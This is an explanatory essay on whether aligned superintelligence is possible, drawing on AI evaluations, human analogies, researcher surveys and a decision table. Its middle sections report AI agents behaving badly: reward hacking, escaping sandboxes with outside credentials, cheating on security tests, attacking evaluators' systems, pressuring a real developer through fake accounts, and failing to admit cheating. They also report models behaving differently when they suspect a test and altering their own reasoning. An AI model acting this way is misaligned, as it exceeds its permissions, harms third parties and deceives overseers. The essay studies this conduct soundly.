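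Even if the critic is right, that would not make alignment impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present level of understanding. Yudkowsky accepts that alignment is possible in principle. He now recommends that humanity stop AI development and use genetic engineering to produce much smarter people, and he has called the genetic engineering "literally the solution to the alignment problem".

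## Evidence from existing AI systems and from humans

Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so the available evidence comes from today's AI systems and humans, and it does not settle whether an aligned superintelligence is possible. A system that cheats on a test shows that not every AI is aligned, which nobody disputes, but it leaves open whether another AI could be. A system that always behaved well would prove that some mind is aligned, but unless it were superintelligent, a skeptic could still say that alignment becomes impossible at higher levels of intelligence. No finite set of tests can confirm or refute a theorem about all possible agents, as the debates that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues staged between language models illustrate.

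Tests of current AI systems can still make some explanations of misbehavior more likely than others. If greater capability by itself makes minds harder to align, more capable systems should misbehave more, whoever trained them. If training matters more, equally capable systems should differ widely in how often they misbehave, and a developer that changes its training methods should see that rate change.

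### How often current systems break the rules

In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI agents' behavior, including reward hacking. For instance, an agent told to repair a program until it passes a test might delete the test. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent. Gray Swan wants the rate to be very close to zero because agents have chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work.

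Good behavior on one test doesn't guarantee it on another. The tracker also measures how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads, such as a web page. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3 percent of the time, the best result, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia. Yet another Google model had the worst result on cheating.

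Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that is supposed to keep an AI away from other computers. The AI could solve most of them only by escaping, so a model that respected the sandbox had to fail most of its tasks. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent, but its gap with Mythos 5.2 is only about four scenarios and means little.

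The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model must hack into a simulated network and find a hidden string of letters and numbers, while following rules about what it may attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five models 475 times each and used another AI to search the records for cheating. This AI can miss cases, so its counts are lower bounds. All five models tried to cheat in some runs by looking up solutions online, attacking computers that were not the target, or probing the scoring software for the answer.

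One model was given a test that was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that asking the models afterward was a poor check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't always help either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions and then carrying them out.

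If *J* forbids cheating, no model in these tests is perfectly aligned. The tests are much weaker evidence about tolerant alignment, which concerns catastrophes. An agent that peeks at an answer has harmed nobody, and nobody knows how to estimate the rate of catastrophes from the rate of peeking.

### Whether misbehavior grows with capability

AISI found no clear trend, in either direction, between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. It concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect this behavior.

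Another AISI test, with a more worrying result, put models in simulated environments where a supply-chain attack would go beyond their assigned task. In such an attack, a hacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in 29.2 percent of runs, sometimes using fake identities to win over simulated developers. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of runs. The behavior became much less common when AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of bounds, which suggests the model had been exploiting vague instructions more than defying clear ones.

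| Test | Models, oldest first | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Using outside credentials or files in Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 | 39%, 21%, 3.1% |
| Completing AISI's simulated supply-chain attack | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 0%, 6.3%, 29.2% |
| Trying to cheat in AISI's hacking challenges | Five models from several developers | No clear trend with capability |

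The first two rows show opposite trends, and the same model can look better or worse depending on the test. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability. Developers also changed the training between versions, partly in response to earlier failures, so a falling rate may reflect better methods or training that happened to cover that kind of test. A cleaner experiment would train small and large models in the same way and compare them. Still, if capability alone drove misbehavior, a rate would be unlikely to fall from 39 percent to 3.1 percent as the models improved. That is decent evidence against a simple law that misbehavior rises with capability over the range tested, but very weak evidence about far more capable minds.

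Risk can also rise while the rate of misbehavior falls. Anthropic called an earlier model, Mythos Preview, its best-aligned so far but said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains this with Anthropic's comparison to mountaineering: a skilled guide may be more careful than a novice but takes climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often but does a hundred times as much damage when it does, the expected damage is ten times as great. Yao demands that the acceptable error rate fall as capability rises for the same reason.

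Most of the misbehavior that developers have reported served the task the user had set. When Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1, it found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. It found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and not pursuing a goal of its own. This is somewhat reassuring about hidden motives, but a superintelligence without them could still be dangerous if it carried out a task in a harmful way, like the device that gets someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up.

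### Models that suspect a test

In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access, as was its normal practice then. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

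*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated parts of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

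Here the model behaved worse when it believed that nothing was real. The more common worry is that a model behaves well because it suspects that someone is checking. These two effects would distort a test in opposite directions, so knowing that a model is suspicious isn't enough to tell which way its results are skewed.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a better measure is whether the suspicion affects what the model does. Anthropic examined this with tools that read a model's internal states, and had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that awareness of a test seemed to shape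 a real choice. This was the case in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

A model's overall rate of rule-breaking doesn't show whether suspecting a test changes its behavior. Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a test in 96 percent of cases and breaks the rules in 3.1 percent of all cases. If the rule-breaking is spread evenly, the suspicion makes no difference. If all of it falls in the 4 percent of cases where the model suspected nothing, the rate there is about 78 percent. To tell these apart, a developer has to compare the same model's behavior with and without the suspicion. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for giving almost no estimate of the size or direction of this effect.

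Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, and newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree on whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good motives if the AI notices the test. Noticing is not itself a sign of bad motives, since an honest student also notices an exam. But to catch an AI that has only learned not to get caught, testers need to make it think that nobody is watching, and they are losing the ability to do so. The other way to catch it is to see how it reaches its decisions, and that is getting harder too. When OpenAI instructed Astra to alter its written reasoning, the model complied in 60.9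 percent of cases for reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, has argued that how AI systems generalize would be easy to study if it weren't for scheming. Researchers could train a model one way, test it in a new situation, and get steadily better at predicting the result. A schemer undermines this method because it is trying to make their predictions wrong. Carlsmith therefore thinks developers have to eliminate scheming by some other means first.

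### Humans as an existence proof

Humans are the only general intelligences that people have observed for more than a few years, and some of them are kind. Ellen complained that researchers rest the possibility of alignment on this as a loose analogy. A careful version goes like this:

1. Humans are general intelligences.
2. Some humans reliably care about other people, including people who can do nothing for them.
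3. So general intelligence is compatible with reliably caring about people.
4. Nothing about greater intelligence would have to destroy that care.
5. So a superintelligence that reliably cares about people is possible.

The first three steps are sound, and they refute the claim that no general intelligence could be aligned with people in the tolerant sense. Any airline pilot could kill everyone on board. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot did so deliberately, and 150 people died. But airlines operate more than 30 million flights in a normal year, and investigators have attributed only a handful of crashes in the history of aviation to a pilot's deliberate act. That is a very low rate of catastrophe for minds that nobody designed, but airlines select and supervise their pilots, who would also die in the crash.

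The fourth step extends the argument to superintelligence, and critics object to it in several ways. One objection is that humans are roughly equal in ability, so a person who betrays others has to worry about police, enemies and a bad reputation. Apparent kindness may therefore be mostly prudence and disappear in a mind that nobody could punish. Parents are the best counterexample. An infant can't retaliate, bargain or understand what is happening, yet most parents look after theirs for years, mostly unobserved and at great personal sacrifice.

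Evolution built parental love because children carry their parents' genes. A critic can object that an AI shares no genes with anyone, but this doesn't show that only evolution could produce such love, just as the origin of flight in birds doesn't show that machines can't fly. People also love adopted children and pets, who don't share their genes. But humans have a poor record with other species. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short and miserable lives, and most of the people who pay for this are not cruel. Ordinary human kindness would not be enough to protect us if a superintelligence related to us as we relate to chickens.

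People with great power are a closer comparison, and their record is alarming. Mao Zedong's policies caused a famine around 1960 that killed tens of millions, and he kept his position. Others have given power up, as George Washington did when he left the presidency in 1797. The record overstates how badly an average person would behave, because people who fight their way to absolute power are unusual. It may also understate the danger, since even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and none has been far more intelligent than everybody else. A few good cases are enough for an existence claim, but no human has had the power that a superintelligence might have, so the fourth step remains an extrapolation.

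Many people who expect AI to go badly accept a version of that extrapolation. Yudkowsky's plan to make much smarter people by genetic engineering relies on their decency surviving the change. Some of his critics argue that if superintelligent humans are acceptable, AIs morally similar to humans should be too. One reader replied that a single brilliant human could not exterminate everyone and rebuild civilization alone, and that enhanced humans would keep most human instincts. How much harm a mind can do doesn't bear on whether it is aligned. The retention of human instincts is a good reason to expect that enhanced humans would be easier to align than machines, and anyone who makes this argument accepts that aligned minds above the human level are possible.

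### The goal that evolution did not instill

Pessimists see humans as evidence that alignment can fail. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution selected our ancestors only for spreading their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning about gradient descent. Even if humans prove that a caring mind can exist, they are also an example of a powerful selection process producing minds that don't share the goal they were selected for.

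Both lessons are correct, but the first is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Humans care about roughly what they consider good because "good" is their word for what they care about. Intelligent spiders would likewise judge that some spiders had excellent values. The existence of kind people shows that minds kind to humans are possible, but it does not suggest that a different process with a different starting point would produce one by default.

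The second lesson has limits too. Some rough numbers support Pope's point that evolution could shape minds only indirectly. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so evolution had less than one bit for every 10,000 connections. Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think human learning is a better comparison for gradient descent than evolution is. A child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is wrong will very likely grow up to think so too, and in that sense you do get what you train for. A commenter objected that societies have condemned adultery just as firmly without preventing it. The two examples are consistent if upbringing instills opinions more reliably than it overrides desires, but training an aligned AI would require doing both.

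Carlsmith, like Kraus, points out that evolution never tested what humans valued, and he adds that humans were not hiding their attitude to reproduction. Offering contraceptives to people 50,000 years ago would probably have revealed within a year that they did not value reproduction for its own sake. Developers can run tests like this on AI systems, so the analogy with evolution overstates how hard it is for them to detect misaligned goals, except where an AI recognizes the test and behaves as the developers want.

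### Whether an AI has to be like a human

The human case would bear more directly on AI if AI minds were humanlike, and the evidence on this is mixed. Language models pick up human concepts from their training text and can play detailed human characters. In some experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Carlsmith interprets this as the model in effect inferring what kind of person would write such code. On this reading, the behavior is strange but still depends on human characters.

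Other behavior looks alien. In one published transcript, an OpenAI model considering whether to cheat kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions" between its sentences. Carlsmith said this gave the impression of an alien mind that might betray you. He also thinks pessimists tend to count such episodes and ignore the successes, though anyone who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023 should have become less worried when most later assistants did not. He pointed out in late 2025 that nobody had yet seen an AI reason that its values were alien to humanity's and that it should therefore take over. The misbehavior that Anthropic and AISI described in 2026 was mostly cheating to finish a task, not reasoning of that kind.

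Carlsmith's main argument doesn't depend on how alien AIs are. He says that calling a mind alien means it will do something odd on *some* unfamiliar inputs. An alien mind would cause disaster only if it went wrong on the inputs that matter, and in a way that involves seizing power. Image classifiers are alien, as adversarial examples show, yet they classify most new photographs well, including photographs unlike those in their training.

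A member of his audience objected that a classifier only responds to what it is shown, whereas a superintelligence would search an enormous number of options for the best one. A critic saw the same danger in Dearnaley's maximizer. The questioner feared that even two people who agree about everyday life might disagree violently about which of all possible futures is best.

Carlsmith accepts that this is a real danger for an AI that maximizes something. He hopes that an AI could instead refuse certain actions outright, as an honest person refuses to tell one lie today even to avoid telling five next year. The AI would check each action against its rules, so a slightly wrong idea of honesty would lead to slightly wrong refusals rather than a search for the strangest possible outcome. But an AI that also pursues a long-term goal may search for actions its rules don't cover. Carlsmith thinks the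 rules would have to block enough of these actions, and he isn't sure that this is very hard.

Humans would fail some of the tests people propose for AI. They resist being shut down and dislike having others rewrite their values, and hardly anyone would trust a single person with unlimited power over the universe. Most people are nevertheless safe to live among, because they obey laws, cooperate and have limited power. Carlsmith infers that an AI could be safe without being either perfectly obedient or fit to rule. He also suspects that an AI that deserves unlimited power more than any human does would be much easier to build than one that deserves it outright.

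## What researchers believe and what each view implies for action

People who argue about AI policy often quote polls of researchers, though a poll can't show whether an aligned superintelligence is possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, a fall 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. The researchers summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI. Thirty-six percent answered "harder" and 21 percent "much harder". A majority also called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, though respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today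 than other problems.

Someone who expects alignment to take ten years and someone who thinks it is impossible could both answer "much harder". The respondents are also experts in AI rather than forecasting, and Grace and colleagues caution against treating their predictions as a reliable guide.

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent when they named "future AI advances" as the cause, and 10 percent when they asked other respondents about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause either outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. No respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine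 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky cofounded, put the median view at something like a 10 percent chance that "this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). That matches the higher of the two medians, but both survey questions covered disempowerment as well as death.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all respondents, 35 percent agreed with the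 statement about turning AIs off, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the alignment literature. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AIs more capable than people, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But people who are already worried may read more about the subject. The link is also weak. Familiarity with another basic alignment concept had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risk, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Field also gave respondents a randomly chosen passage to read, in some cases one by Russell on alignment, and their opinions barely changed.

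Newer surveys are smaller. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40 percent wanted developers to slow work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop this work. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3 percent of researchers were *most* worried about out-of-control AI, but the other 97 percent would include both those who rank the danger second and those who dismiss it.

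None of these surveys asks whether alignment is possible in principle. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers don't think their field is on track to solve the problem, which is compatible with either answer. Estimates of the probability of doom don't show what people believe about this either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy together at almost 100 percent, although Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible and Yampolskiy does not.

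A clean survey would ask separately whether any superintelligence could have, say, a less than 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in its lifetime, and whether people will manage to build such a system before somebody builds an unaligned one. It would also have to define its terms. A commenter on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) observed that some people use "alignment" for an AI that acts roughly like a well-intentioned person, while others mean something far more demanding.

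### What follows from each view

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody should ever build a superintelligence. That would follow if every superintelligence carried a large risk of extinction, but his arguments at most rule out a risk of exactly zero. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses much of the same material, including the order "Disobey!", Löb's theorem and the harming problem of Alfonseca and colleagues. Haider agrees that complete control is impossible, but recommends accepting a small error rate and focusing on detecting misbehavior early, monitoring AIs as they run, and keeping people able to intervene. The two differ over how small the remaining risk can be, and the theorems don't settle that. Despite its impossibility claims, *The Alignment Trap* also leaves people the options of limiting AI's capability, accepting a risk they can't verify, or inventing safety methods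 that go beyond verification.

MIRI's statement *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, makes the same prediction as their book but adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. If MIRI is right about the danger, its case for a halt holds whether or not an aligned superintelligence is possible. That possibility matters for what people should do during the halt and whether it should ever end.

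Melo and colleagues advise people to build only from parts that come with proofs. This is good advice for anyone who has a trustworthy judge function and can make useful systems this way, but undecidability doesn't make every other method unsafe. Nayebi's advice to narrow the tasks fits his results better, since his bounds grow with the size of the task. Yampolskiy could accept it too, because he objects to superintelligence, not narrow tools. Neither policy stops a competitor from building something general and unproven.

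Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues want many AIs with different goals. This is close to the opposite of a halt, since it requires people to create more systems that the researchers believe nobody can align.

Others think that people can improve current methods step by step and should continue with care. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who says that a solvable problem is not yet solved and that people "have to actually keep doing the work". The article places the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in the same camp. He thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent if governments coordinated and invested heavily in safety, because the risk depends a lot on how hard people try. This view supports continuing only if people make that effort.

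An AI company could act on this view by delaying its next model for a few weeks while it works on security and alignment. The delay is worthwhile only if a few weeks of work can make the model noticeably safer. It would be pointless if alignment were impossible, and far too short if the problem needed decades of work.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look*, July 2026). The group assumes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can be better prepared for it.

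Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the premise of all these policies because he thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown. TVW quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. In his view, strict controls on who may build advanced AI could do more harm than the AI itself.

### A worked decision

An example with made-up numbers shows where the views differ. Human extinction scores 0, an aligned superintelligence today scores 100, and a future that never has one scores 50. An aligned superintelligence in 30 years scores 95, because people would go without its benefits until then. Thirty years of research lowers the score by 1 point. People can build a superintelligence now, never build one, or do the research and build one only if the research succeeds.

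Now consider three possible states of the world:

- Alignment is impossible, so any superintelligence kills everyone.
- Alignment is possible but not findable in time. A superintelligence built now has a 5 percent chance of being aligned, and 30 years of research has an 80 percent chance of finding a method that works.
- Current methods are nearly good enough. A superintelligence built now has a 98 percent chance of being aligned, and the research is certain to succeed.

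| | Build now | Never build | Research first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 50 | 49 |
| Possible, but not findable in time | 5 | 50 | 85 |
| Current methods nearly good enough | 98 | 50 | 94 |

The 85 comes from an 80 percent chance of 95 and a 20 percent chance of 50, minus one point for the research. Building now is by far the worst choice in the first two rows, so Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky can support the same treaty today. They disagree about the right-hand column, where research scores one point lower than a permanent ban if alignment is impossible and 35 points higher if it is merely hard to find.

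Someone unsure which of these two rows is true should favor the research unless they are more than 97 percent confident that alignment is impossible. But this assumes that people can tell whether the research has succeeded. Suppose that whenever it fails, there is a 20 percent chance that they wrongly think it has succeeded and build superintelligence. The value of research then falls from 49 to 39 in the first row and from 85 to 83 in the second, and the confidence threshold drops from 97 to 75 percent. For someone who strongly suspects that alignment is impossible, a convincing but false solution is therefore a much greater danger than wasted money.

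The step-by-step camp differs from both in the third row. Building now wins there, but only by 4 points. If the risk were 7 percent, which Greenblatt thinks a serious effort could achieve, instead of 2 percent, building now would score 93 and waiting would win by a point. People who value the cures and wealth of the next 30 years more highly would still favor building now.

The table also assumes that no one builds superintelligence after a halt. Suppose instead that if one careful developer stops, a careless rival will build it anyway, with a 2 percent chance of success rather than the careful developer's 5 percent. The careful developer can then argue for joining the race because 5 percent is better than 2. A believable proof that alignment is impossible would remove this excuse, because both developers' chances would be 0, but a pessimistic estimate would not.

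### A prize for a proof of impossibility

This is roughly the hope behind *if we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a forum post that proposes a $10 million "Impossibility X-Prize" for a proof that alignment is impossible. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. If they had clearly proved the opposite, the post argues, governments would have had a strong reason to secure the world's uranium. It argues that a clear proof that alignment is impossible would likewise strengthen the case for regulation.

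The physicists could do their calculation because they agreed on the equations. The post acknowledges that the prize would first need sufficient definitions of "alignment" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and this is the main obstacle. Now that AI systems can prove hard theorems, finding a proof may be easier than agreeing on what to prove. A suitable statement might have this form:

In world *W*, every mind *m* in *S* has a probability greater than ε of causing an event in *C* within *T* years.

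Each letter needs a definition that both sides accept before anyone starts work.

- *S* is the set of superintelligent minds. It needs a test of ability and a limit on hardware, or Roko's lookup table would refute the statement. It also has to require that the minds do useful work, or a superintelligence that stays silent would refute it.
- *C* is the set of catastrophes. It has to describe effects in the world. If it covered only outputs that a computable judge function rejects, the filter that Melo and colleagues describe could block every one of them, and the statement would be false.
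- *W* is a model of the world, including its physics, its people, rival AIs and anyone who might tamper with the system. The proof would apply to reality only as far as *W* does.
- *T* and ε say how long the AI has to remain safe and how much risk is acceptable.

The choice of ε determines whether the proof would matter. In the example above, building after 30 years of research is better than never building as long as the risk is below about 47 percent. If a future without superintelligence scored 90 instead of 50, the limit would be about 5 percent. A proof that the risk can never be exactly zero would not change the decision in either case. The best-known impossibility results concern whether the risk can be exactly zero or the lack of a general test.

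Alfonseca and colleagues showed that every checker misjudges some program, but winning the prize requires a result about every superintelligence, including one designed to be easy to check.

An impossibility prize would be simpler to judge than a prize for solving alignment, because a computer can check a proof and the judges would only have to decide whether the definitions fit. For an alignment prize, *Convincing All Capability Researchers* discusses proposals to require both Yudkowsky and Christiano to approve the winner, and notes that the two could not settle their disagreement over one of Christiano's own approaches. But a company facing an impossibility proof would dispute the definitions, saying that its system falls outside *S* or that *W* leaves out its safeguards.

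The money might therefore do more good as a reward for the statement than for the proof. Entrants could submit definitions, and AI provers could try to prove or refute them. A draft has missed what people care about if a prover quickly refutes it with a machine that does nothing, or proves it by finding an input for which no output is acceptable. The prize for the theorem should then go to whoever proves or disproves the surviving statement, since one proven exception would be at least as valuable as a proof that there are none.
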